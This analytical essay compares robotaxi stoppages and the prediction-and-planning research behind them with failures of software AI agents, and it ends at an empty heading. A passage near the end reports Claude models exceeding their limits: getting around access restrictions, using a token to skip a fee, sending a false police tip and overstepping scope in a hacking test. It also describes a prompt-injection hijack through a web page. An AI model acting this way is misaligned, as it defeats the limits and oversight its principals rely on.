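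A driver joining at 50 mph covers 30 metres in about 1.3 seconds, so anyone who hadn't spotted the Waymo from the ramp had almost no time to react. Continuing to the next exit would probably have been safer, even though the car wasn't supposed to be there, so choosing to stop was a judgement failure. The earlier routing error was a system fault, meaning a breakdown in the car's equipment or the company's operations rather than a mistake about the street.

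A passenger in Miami described a similar stop in March 2026. Because of construction, the car reached the edge of its service area, braked abruptly and stopped diagonally across a freeway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes, with other cars swerving around it, until someone towed it.

A car can also hurt someone by staying still, as when a Waymo in Scottsdale stopped with its wheel on a teenager's foot for more than eight minutes. This was a perception failure if the software hadn't located his foot, and a judgement failure if it had. The boy could have told a human driver to move the car, even if the driver couldn't see his foot.

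### How remote assistance works

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the remote staff who help their vehicles. Among the published replies, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the staff at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo's reply gives the fullest account for robotaxis. A request goes roughly like this:

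1. The car meets something ambiguous, and its software sends a question. It may do this even when it could safely continue.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent with the right certification. Nobody has been watching the car up to this point.
3. The agent reviews the situation and answers the question or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle. On average, the answer arrives within seconds.
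4. Meanwhile the car remains in control of its own driving. In the "vast majority" of cases, according to Waymo, the software resolves the question before the agent answers.
5. If advice does arrive, the software checks it against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it.

A senior team in the United States deals with crashes, police and towing. Waymo says its staff do not drive the cars remotely. It has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

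Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. About half of them work in the Philippines. If there were still about 70 agents on duty in late October, when Waymo had more than 4,000 cars, there would have been about 60 cars for each agent.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), and the staffing figures aren't enough to estimate it. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer 8,400 an hour. Waymo's fleet drove a combined total of about 24,000 miles each hour, so the agents would be answering one request about every 3 miles. If they were busy only 1% of the time, they would be answering one about every 280 miles.

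Only Motional, a robotaxi developer, gave figures on what its cars need help with. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. Motional doesn't say what the other sessions now involve. If most involve encounters with people, the change would fit the view that interaction with people is the main source of failure. The company's example of a request for help involves unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area.

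Markey's office also found that Waymo was the only company with overseas agents, and the only one where a substantial share of agents had no US driving licence. Average one-way transmission delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies. These delays probably matter little for advice that takes seconds to give, since the car handles its own braking, although the report treats them as a serious risk. They matter more when someone drives the car remotely, though at 10 mph it travels only about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

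More worryingly, remote assistance can add human error. Every company said its software would ignore dangerous guidance, but a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

Remote assistance can keep failures out of the public record. Suppose a road worker waves a robotaxi through and the software can't tell whether the wave is meant for it. The car stops, a remote agent tells it to go, and it drives on after 20 seconds. This is an interaction failure, but it causes no crash, and California's new immobilisation reports exclude stops that end with advice. A perception failure goes unrecorded in the same way when an agent identifies a sign that the software couldn't read. Public records therefore undercount both kinds of failure, and nobody outside the companies knows which is undercounted more.

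### The San Francisco power cut

The system failed publicly on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

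Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos were operating in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or nearly two per car. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) presents these figures, which come from Waymo, alongside the city's records. In 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Only those retrievals would count as immobilisations under the definition California has since adopted, so about 1,500 of the stops would not be reported as immobilisations.

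Waymos also got in the way of three emergency responses. Firefighters at the substation had to move one that was blocking traffic so that more crews could get in. Another delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A third blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and a dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold ten minutes later. In about five hours, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it waiting. The agency doesn't say whether the delays harmed anyone, and it acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

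Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo suspended it at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., because cars already stuck in traffic couldn't leave.

A surge of requests about dark traffic signals doesn't fully explain the backlog. Even if the cars had sent one request for each of the 7,000 signals, at 30 seconds each, 70 agents could have handled the roughly 58 hours of work in 50 minutes. Either too many requests arrived at once, or they took much longer than usual, or too few agents were free to answer them. Gridlock probably made things worse. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a post by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. Freeing them may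 require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

There may have been an underlying interaction failure. A junction whose traffic lights have lost power works like the four-way stops where Brown filmed driverless cars hesitating. Waymo doesn't say whether the lights or the other drivers made its cars hesitate. It responded by sending the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross more decisively, which suggests that the lights were the larger problem.

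Waymo had trouble with crowds again on 4 July 2026. According to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026), more than 30 of its cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, and several needed towing because their batteries had died in the holiday traffic.

### A hundred cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) gives a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 cars. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that other passengers were stranded for hours. Police said nobody was hurt, though videos showed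 other vehicles running into the backs of stalled robotaxis.

When police announced the system failure, they had not established its cause, so it's unclear why the cars didn't at least pull over. The scale suggests a fault in something the cars shared, such as a server or a network. This kind of failure would not stop a hundred human taxi drivers at once, and better detection or understanding of people would not prevent it. By late April China had suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

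### What fire and police departments have recorded

San Francisco has the longest record of blocked streets. By August 2023 the city had received reports of almost 600 unexpected stops since driverless service began, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The fire department had filed 55 reports that year, according to Mission Local (2023). In one, a Cruise car kept advancing towards crews and hoses at a house fire on Hayes Street. A firefighter shouted at it, banged on its bonnet and then smashed a window to make it stop. Four of the reports came from one day in March, when a windstorm felled a record number of trees.

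The power cut gives a rough idea of how incomplete such records are. City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times over almost the same hours, or about 38 times for every reported incident. Some of those stops probably bothered nobody, and a quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. But city staff were too busy to write everything down, so records may be least complete when stops cause the most harm.

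Austin's figures have the same weakness, because they include only what people report to the city. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) lists 172 incidents involving Waymos between July 2024 and early March 2026, and the city classed about a third of them as safety issues. For all companies, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports 230 incidents since 2023, and The Austin Chronicle later reported 248. These totals include collisions and near misses as well as blocked streets.

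Near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a Waymo attempting a U-turn stopped sideways across the road with an ambulance behind it, and a police officer had to get in and drive it away. Police and firefighters also spent several minutes trying to direct Waymos with hand signals while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after someone contacted remote assistance. City officials said the initial blockage did not affect patient care.

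San Francisco's firefighters normally begin by gesturing at a stuck car, which would usually be enough with a human driver. If that doesn't work, they speak to the company through the car's outside microphone and speaker. If remote staff can't move the car, the company releases it for a firefighter to drive. A crew may go through all these steps while a building is burning.

In the July 2026 federal warning about first responders, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, also rejected the defence that unusual situations are to blame. He wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). But some of his examples are failures of perception or judgement rather than interaction, such as cars not recognising or responding to flares, smoke, fire and cones.

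Officials in Austin and San Francisco have told NHTSA that Waymo's behaviour around emergencies improved for a while and then got worse, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. This is their impression from dealing with the cars at work, not a measured rate. Waymo's fleet also grew, which would have produced more bad encounters even if the cars' behaviour had not changed.

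States have responded with new rules. Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). The ambulance delay during the power cut would probably have met that threshold, but the several minutes of ignored hand signals in Austin would not have.

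### Sorting the stoppages

The table applies the test used for the recalls, with a fourth class for plain system faults.

| Case | Class | Could also be |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car advanced on fire hoses, 2023 | Perception | Interaction or judgement |
| Waymo stopped on US 101, October 2025 | System fault | Judgement |
| Waymo stayed on a teenager's foot, November 2025 | Perception | Judgement or interaction |
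| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | System fault | Judgement or interaction |
| Waymos ignored hand signals in Austin, early 2026 | Interaction | Perception |
| Waymo blocked a Miami on-ramp, March 2026 | Judgement | System fault |
| Apollo Go shutdown in Wuhan, March 2026 | System fault | – |
| Waymos stuck at the fireworks, July 2026 | System fault | Judgement |

System faults account for four of the eight cases and nearly all of the cars. Only one case is best classed as interaction. These are well-known incidents rather than a sample, so the proportions mean little. But the largest stoppages came from running a large fleet with shared software, staff and service area, so they don't support the view that robotaxis fail because they misread people, or the view that they fail because of perception errors.

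The people-first view better explains why the stops last so long. If a taxi's engine dies, the driver can put the car in neutral and let two firefighters push it aside, and a confused driver will move when a paramedic shouts. During the power cut, an ambulance crew had no such way to move the Waymo in front of them. The stop may have begun as a staffing problem, but it lasted so long partly because the people at the scene couldn't communicate with the car or the company.

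How long each stop lasted would show how much this matters, particularly when someone tried to direct the car. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

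## Whether better prediction and planning are solving interaction

Driverless cars would avoid some stops if they could settle who goes first without help. Optimists think they will learn to do this with more data, because judging whether a driver will let the car in is a prediction, like predicting where a van will be in two seconds. Doubters reply that the driver's choice depends partly on what the car does and on what the driver expects of driverless cars. If so, the car cannot simply predict the choice and then react to it.

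### The freezing robot problem

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes how a robot can fail when it first predicts how people will move and then plans around those predictions. In a dense enough crowd, the planner finds every path forward unsafe, so the robot stops or takes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists. Trautman, who worked on this with Andreas Krause, calls it the freezing robot problem.

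Growing uncertainty is part of the cause. Suppose a robotaxi needs to merge into a lane where cars are travelling at 22 mph with 20 metres between them. The robotaxi is 5 metres long and its planner requires 5 metres clear at each end, so it needs a gap of 15 metres. The gap is big enough now, but merging takes three seconds, and the other cars' speeds could each change by 1 metre per second. By then the car in front could be 3 metres further back than expected and the car behind 3 metres further forward, which would leave only 14 metres. The planner rejects the gap, and it rejects the next one for the same reason.

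Better forecasts would solve that version, but not one with denser traffic. If the cars are 12 metres apart, a perfect forecast will show that no gap will reach 15 metres if everyone carries on as before, so a robotaxi that needs 15 metres waits until the traffic thins. A human driver would signal and edge over, which would usually prompt the driver behind to slow down. Driving 1 metre per second slower for three seconds adds the missing 3 metres.

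Trautman proves a general version of this. If people's paths are fixed, the robot's best path gets worse without limit as more people fill the same space, even if the robot knows every path in advance. In one run in a Caltech dining hall, people were walking between one another while his robot, which did not anticipate cooperation, tried to go around them and hit a wall.

### Planning for how others will respond

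The remedy is to estimate how people will respond to each thing the car might do. The two approaches look almost the same on paper:

| Predict first, then plan | Predict responses while planning |
|---|---|
| Choose r to minimise Σ p(h ∣ z) × C(r, h) | Choose r to minimise Σ p(h ∣ z, r) × C(r, h) |

- r is a path the robotaxi could take.
- h is one combination of paths that the other road users could take.
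- z is everything the car has observed so far.
- p(h ∣ z) is the probability of h given those observations, and p(h ∣ z, r) is the probability of h if the car also takes path r.
- C(r, h) is the cost if r and h both happen, counting delay and a large penalty for a collision.
- Σ adds up the results for every possible h.

The extra r can reverse the decision. Suppose that waiting carries a penalty of 4. Moving over carries a penalty of 1 if the driver behind makes room, and 10 if the driver doesn't and the robotaxi has to brake and retreat. Drivers rarely open a gap for no reason, so a forecast that ignores the robotaxi's own movement might put the chance of the driver making room at 5%. The expected penalty for moving over is then 9.55, so the car waits. But if drivers make room 80% of the time when a car starts to edge over, the expected penalty is 2.8, and the car should go.

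The second approach is riskier if the estimate is wrong. Moving over is worthwhile here only if the chance of the driver making room is above two-thirds. If the software estimates 80% and the true chance is 50%, the car will move over when waiting would be better. Trautman warns that a robot that expects everyone to give way would be "overaggressive and potentially dangerous". He prefers to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and estimate the most likely combination of paths for everyone in it. If someone keeps coming toward the robot, the new observations outweigh the expectation that they will give way, and the robot goes around them.

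He tested this in the dining hall over 488 runs. At nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler one that only reacted to nearby obstacles could not handle crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. However, the robot moved among pedestrians indoors, where a misjudgement does far less harm than on a road.

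### Influencing drivers, and estimating how selfish they are

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied the idea to driving. They infer drivers' goals from human behaviour, then assume that a driver will choose the best response to whatever the car does. In their example, a planner that treats the other car as a moving obstacle merges behind it, while one that predicts the driver will brake merges ahead.

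Other tactics emerged without anyone programming them as signals. The car blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get another driver to go first. Backing up could end the kind of stand-off that Brown filmed at four-way stops. A user study suggested that the car could influence drivers as intended, but not every tactic is acceptable. Blocking two lanes, for example, would infuriate people.

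*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the underlying model as a leader–follower game, in which one side moves and the other responds. On a real road, both drivers may think they are leading. A car can reduce that risk by testing the other driver first, for example by edging over slightly and checking whether the car behind slows. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) includes such actions, which the car takes partly to learn about the driver.

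Drivers also differ in how much they care about others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, represent this with an angle, φ:

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

At 0° a driver is purely selfish, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other driver's reward counts. A negative angle describes someone who gains from the other driver's loss. Suppose an oncoming driver would lose 2 by slowing down, and a robotaxi waiting to turn left would gain 3. At 0° the oncoming driver's utility from slowing is −2, so the driver keeps going. At 45° it is about +0.7, so the driver yields.

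The car can't observe a driver's angle directly, so its software calculates the path each possible angle would produce and picks the angle whose path is closest to the one the driver actually took. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on a Californian freeway. Treating all drivers as selfish players in a game cut the prediction error by only 5% compared with forecasting each car separately. Giving drivers fixed angles cut it by 18%, and updating the angles during the merge cut it by 25%. Most of the improvement came from letting drivers differ. But these drivers were responding to other humans, so the test doesn't show how they would have treated a robotaxi.

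### Learning from 447,000 hours of driving

Newer systems learn such patterns from data, without a separate term for selfishness. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe Waymo models trained on 447,000 hours of driving. The models forecast eight road users together, up to 11 seconds ahead, in small steps. In simplified form:

p(everyone's paths ∣ scene) = product, over all steps and road users, of p(next movement ∣ everyone's earlier movements, scene)

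The models predict each movement from everyone's earlier ones, so a forecast can include a driver who slows after another car edges over. The researchers then trained the models a little further to plan a route for the robotaxi alone, and tested them in simulated traffic. A test counted as a failure if the car crashed or travelled a much longer or much shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power for training.

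This is the best evidence for the optimists, because one general method reduced crashes, excessive hesitation and excessive boldness taken together. But the curve fitted to the results includes a constant that more computing power would not remove. Suppose a model fails 100 tests, the constant accounts for 20 of those failures, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the rest. Failures would fall to 60, then 40, then 30, but never below 20.

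The forecasting error levels off in a similar way. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too little data and real randomness in what people do. They also suspect that the models receive too little detail from perception. The input for each road user was position, heading, speed and size, but not gaze or hand movements, so the parents who waved a car on in Brown's video would have been represented only as two stationary boxes at a kerb. Some of the apparent limits on predicting people may therefore come from how little information the car passes from perception to prediction.

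*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal data of several driving models to see where they predicted nearby vehicles would go. The models drove well on average, but in near-collisions they often registered the critical vehicle too late. Removing other vehicles at random made the models drive worse, although emptier roads should be easier, which suggests that they relied partly on irrelevant cars. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside a model, its plan generally became safer. This supports the view that better prediction would help, but the researchers measured the improvement in the model's internal plan, not on a road.

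### Practising on simulated road users

A self-driving car can't learn to negotiate with other drivers from recordings alone, because recorded drivers never respond to it. Many simulators instead control the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps each car in its lane at a safe distance from the one ahead. These simulated drivers are predictable and don't respond as people would to a car edging in from the side.

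*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula-driven cars in the older test with cars driven by a model that had learned from real traffic. This reduced the difference between simulated and recorded traffic by about three-quarters, on a measure of how close cars come to colliding. Planners that had learned from data performed better relative to rule-based planners in the new traffic, which suggests that the older test had understated the learned planners' ability to interact.

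Even so, a planner can get good at handling one kind of simulated driver and remain bad with others. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 1,000 random scenes and 1,000 chosen for difficult interactions. A planner scored zero on a scene if it caused a crash, left the road or failed to reach its goal. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Planner | Random scenes, formula traffic | Interactive scenes, formula traffic | Interactive scenes, self-play traffic | Interactive scenes, cautious traffic |
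|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 64 | 24 | 29 | 8 |
| Trained by self-play | 58 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Hybrid of the two | 69 | 57 | 74 | 39 |

The rule-based planner cannot negotiate with other drivers, yet it scores 92 on a widely used older test, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that a planner can negotiate. It does worst among cautious drivers because they block its way and it cannot negotiate past them. When two cars both yield, they can hold each other up for a long time.

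Self-play means training a car against copies of itself, so that the surrounding traffic improves as the car does. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum. Its weakness is that the copies share the car's habits. In Distelzweig and colleagues' tests, a self-play planner almost never caused a crash among its copies, but its crash rate was about ten times higher in traffic controlled by a formula. Its performance in that traffic did not improve steadily, even with 100 billion steps of training.

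*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports a similar problem in software intended for Tartu, Estonia. The simulated cars got through junctions without collisions but relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, which is close to the danger Trautman warned of. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards cars for behaving like a model of human drivers, which is meant to prevent such habits. Another approach is to vary the copies' driving styles, as a system called GigaFlow did over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Distelzweig and colleagues consider it highly effective but computationally demanding.

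Better simulated traffic is therefore improving how cars deal with other cars. There is much less evidence about pedestrians. In Distelzweig and colleagues' tests, pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded movements, and there are no working stop signs or traffic lights, so a planner could get a perfect score without working out who goes first at a crossing or a four-way stop. Researchers have not agreed on what makes a simulation realistic, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026).

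### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's cars became bolder on real roads during 2025. By June they were starting to roll at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro hacia una mayor agresividad* (2025) reports that the cars also hesitated less, passed closer to obstacles and overtook sooner.

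Waymo made the change deliberately. Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, told The Wall Street Journal that Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic and the company could not otherwise have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco. One regular passenger used to avoid taking Waymos downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but she now thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver.

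Other people were less pleased. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign. Another Waymo startled a man in a crosswalk by accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Human drivers do this too, because the cross traffic is already waiting for the first car, so the move could be skillful as well as impatient. One resident had heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop, but the company says its cars are designed to stop completely.

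Bolder driving doesn't prove that the cars predict people better, because boldness can be set separately. Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted how strongly each simulated car favoured making progress, so that differences in boldness would not distort their comparison. Some of Waymo's changes may not involve prediction. Ludwick's example was crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, which is a choice between conflicting traffic rules.

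Waymo's injury figures show no sign that bolder driving has made its cars more dangerous. In late 2025 the company reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and its latest figure is 95%. Its cars still seldom injure pedestrians. But these totals are cumulative, so a change in the most recent miles might not be visible in them.

Assertiveness can also be wrong for the situation. Edging into an opening is often right in ordinary traffic, but a Waymo should not have tried it during the highway patrol's traffic break. Potter does not link that incident to the change in driving style, and the two may be unrelated.

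### When people learn how the cars behave

If the optimists are right, hesitation and near misses should keep falling as companies add data and computing power. The doubters expect progress to stall in encounters that depend on gesture and timing. A long pause at a four-way stop probably reflects the confidence threshold the planner must meet before the car moves, rather than slow computing, since Waymo's simulated cars chose a new action ten times a second. Not all doubters think the problem is insoluble. Pelikan told Stockholm University that if technical researchers can build algorithms that handle what the videos show, the knowledge can eventually reach industry.

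The harder objection is that people change their behaviour once they learn how the cars behave. In the merge example, merging was worthwhile because 80% of drivers made room. Suppose drivers discover that a robotaxi always backs off if they hold their position. The share who make room might fall to 50%, and a car that still relied on the old figure would keep starting merges it should not attempt. The company could retrain the car on newer data and make it more assertive, but drivers would adjust again. Pedestrians have a similar reason to step out in front of cars that reliably stop, as Millard-Ball's crossing game predicts.

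Software updates add to the problem because they can change how thousands of cars drive overnight, while human drivers don't all change their habits at once. A pedestrian who has learned that Waymos wait until she reaches the far kerb may be surprised by one that moves as soon as she clears its bumper.

Optimists can answer that this is still a prediction problem, even if the behavior being predicted keeps changing, and that a large fleet gathers new data quickly. That may be enough if people settle into stable habits around the cars, but it requires data on how people treat driverless cars in particular. Baniodeh and colleagues used only miles driven by humans, so their results show how people respond to human drivers.

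Waymo could test whether drivers adapt to its cars by running the same software in Phoenix, where people have had years to get used to them, and in Denver, where they are new. If drivers in Phoenix cut in front of the cars more often, even after allowing for local driving habits, that would suggest they had learned to exploit the cars' caution. The evidence would be much stronger if drivers in Denver also began to cut in more often as they got used to the cars.

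## What this implies for other AI agents that perceive well

An AI agent that books hotels must read a screen correctly and work out what a person wants, which are much the same two jobs a robotaxi has. Delivery robots do both jobs on the pavement. Companies also now deploy computer-use agents, which click and type in websites and desktop software, and customer-service agents, which talk to customers and look up or change their records.

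A self-driving car must act within seconds, among strangers, under a traffic code that everyone on the road is supposed to know. A software agent usually works for one person, who has told it what to do, and it can often pause, ask a question or undo a step. Applying lessons from robotaxis to software agents therefore requires separate evidence.

### Misreading the screen and misreading the user

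Few of the computer-use agent failures that researchers have categorized by cause came from clicking the wrong thing. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs marked as failures on five standard tests. The automatic checker had wrongly failed 16 successful runs, another seven runs had impossible tasks, and five were unclear, which left 122 genuine failures.

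| What went wrong | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had no effect | 36 | 30% |
| Kept returning to a plan that didn't work | 20 | 16% |
| Violated the task's instructions | 18 | 15% |
| Clicked the wrong place or control | 9 | 7% |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 7% |
| Other or unclear | 31 | 25% |

The 36 runs in the largest category are hard to classify as failures of perception or judgement. In one, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to display "No Results". This was a perception failure if the agent didn't detect that the page hadn't changed, and a judgement failure if it did and clicked anyway. Perception could therefore account for 7% to 37% of the failures, depending on how those 36 runs are classified. The two AI models that first labelled the runs agreed only moderately on causes, though human reviewers settled their disagreements.

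A larger study points more firmly to judgement. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people tagged the errors in 579 failed runs. In 86% of the runs, they found at least one case where the agent perceived its surroundings correctly but could not form a sound plan. A run could have several tags, so perception errors may have contributed to many of the same failures.

*τ-Knowledge* (2026) comes closest to testing whether perfect information would have prevented a failure. Its agents serve customers of a simulated bank and must search internal documents for the relevant rules. With the best search method, the models succeeded on 19.2% of tasks on average. When given every document they needed, they succeeded on 32.2%, so perfect search would have prevented only about one failure in six. Searching documents differs from reading a screen, and newer models have outperformed the ones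 tested, but the same method of supplying perfect information would settle the dispute over Waymo's closed lanes.

Misreading the user seems to matter more. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same 74 tasks in two forms. In the first, the agent received the full original instruction. In the second, a language model played a user, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline, who made the request in their own words and answered the agent's questions. Average task completion fell from 68.9% with the full instruction to 44.1% with the simulated user.

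Agents fell 55.9 points short when users phrased the requests. Giving them the full instruction removed 24.8 of those points, or 44%. The full instruction tells the agent what the user wants, so this reduction is a rough measure of interaction failure, though probably an overestimate. In 11% of the cases where an agent did worse for a user, the user had asked it to stop at a draft or let them review the work, and the checker scored that as a failure. In another 17%, the user had never mentioned the missing requirement, which a human assistant might also have missed.

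In 60% of the cases, though, the agent addressed the user's request and still got it wrong. One user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. The suggestion met three of the four requirements, and the user rated it 2 out of 5.

*VitaBench* (2025) attributes a much smaller share to interaction, 7.9% of 76 failures, against 61.8% for reasoning. Its interaction category covers mistakes in managing the conversation, such as failing to ask about an ambiguous request. Li and colleagues changed the wording and measured the effect, so their figure also includes reasoning that went wrong because the request was vague. As with California's disengagement reports, the measured size of the interaction problem depends heavily on how researchers count it.

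How an agent fails also depends on whether the user's wishes change. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites, in some settings also giving them images from the user's point of view. In the ordinary computer-use setting, 90.2% of failures occurred because the agent didn't match the user's description to the right item on the site. In the first-person settings, two of the four models failed most often because they chose an item before it was clear which one the user meant, or pursued it after the request had changed.

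### When stopping does harm

An agent that leaves a web form half-finished rarely gets in anyone's way, unlike a robotaxi that stops in a live lane, which can hold up an ambulance. But the agent can harm its user by stopping between two steps that belong together. If it cancels a flight and stops before booking the replacement, the user is worse off than if it had never started. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on training computer-use agents, counts stopping at a critical point as an error if the user has explicitly allowed the agent to continue.

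Software agents seem to err more often by carrying on too long than by stopping too early. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools. In 48.6% of failed runs, the agent kept using the tools intensively without recovering, and in 26.7% it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. Dong and colleagues also found far more pointless repetition than early stopping. In tests on business software, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that some failed runs ended after almost no actions, while others continued past 30.

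More serious examples come from the AI company Anthropic, whose *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its Claude models running commands on other people's servers, submitting a sensitive form and getting around access restrictions. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

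That report gives no rate, but a separate test does. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The figure is a poor guide to everyday use because the task was a hacking challenge, the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

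The apparent contrast between Claude's persistence and a robotaxi's caution comes partly from what companies report. An agent that gives up too easily would not appear in a report on unintended actions. Robotaxis also carry on when they should stop, as Waymo's did when they drove between cones into closed lanes. Both cases suggest that designers should decide in advance where an agent can safely stop. For software, that is usually just before a step it can't undo, such as submitting a form.

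### Whose instructions count

Drivers learn that a police officer's raised hand outranks a green light, and a software agent must similarly judge what authority a text has when someone other than its user wrote it. A security researcher named Rehberger took control of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by having it summarise a web page, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. A web page's author has no authority over an agent that is only reading the page. But the agent's usual way of reading failed on this page, as Rehberger intended, and its attempts to get around the failure led it to do what he wanted.

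Customers can mislead an agent too. In one *τ-Knowledge* task, the bank's system shows that a disputed payment is still under review, but the customer claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many agents pay without checking. Trusting customers too much accounted for about 4% of failures in *τ-Knowledge*, compared with roughly 23% for poor searching and unwarranted assumptions.

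*VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested the problem directly in 3,300 simulated phone calls. In about a third of its 100 scenarios, the caller pressures the agent about things such as identity checks, confidential information or the order of required steps. Agents completed 65.8% of simple calls and 52.2% of complex ones. Every agent did worst on the complex calls, so complicated requests caused more trouble than pushy callers. The LiveKit Agents system, for example, succeeded on 78.1% of the calls with pressure and 59.6% of the complex ones.

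An average success rate of 78% is less reassuring against a fraudster, who can keep calling. A pedestrian who waves a car through seldom has a reason to be so persistent. If every failure let the caller through, which overstates the danger, a fraudster who made five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 71% of the time.

Software agents have an advantage over robotaxis because they can often check a claim. The bank's agent only had to rely on its own records over the customer's word. A robotaxi can't look up whether the person waving at it is a real police officer, and in traffic it may not have time to ask.

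### What a question costs

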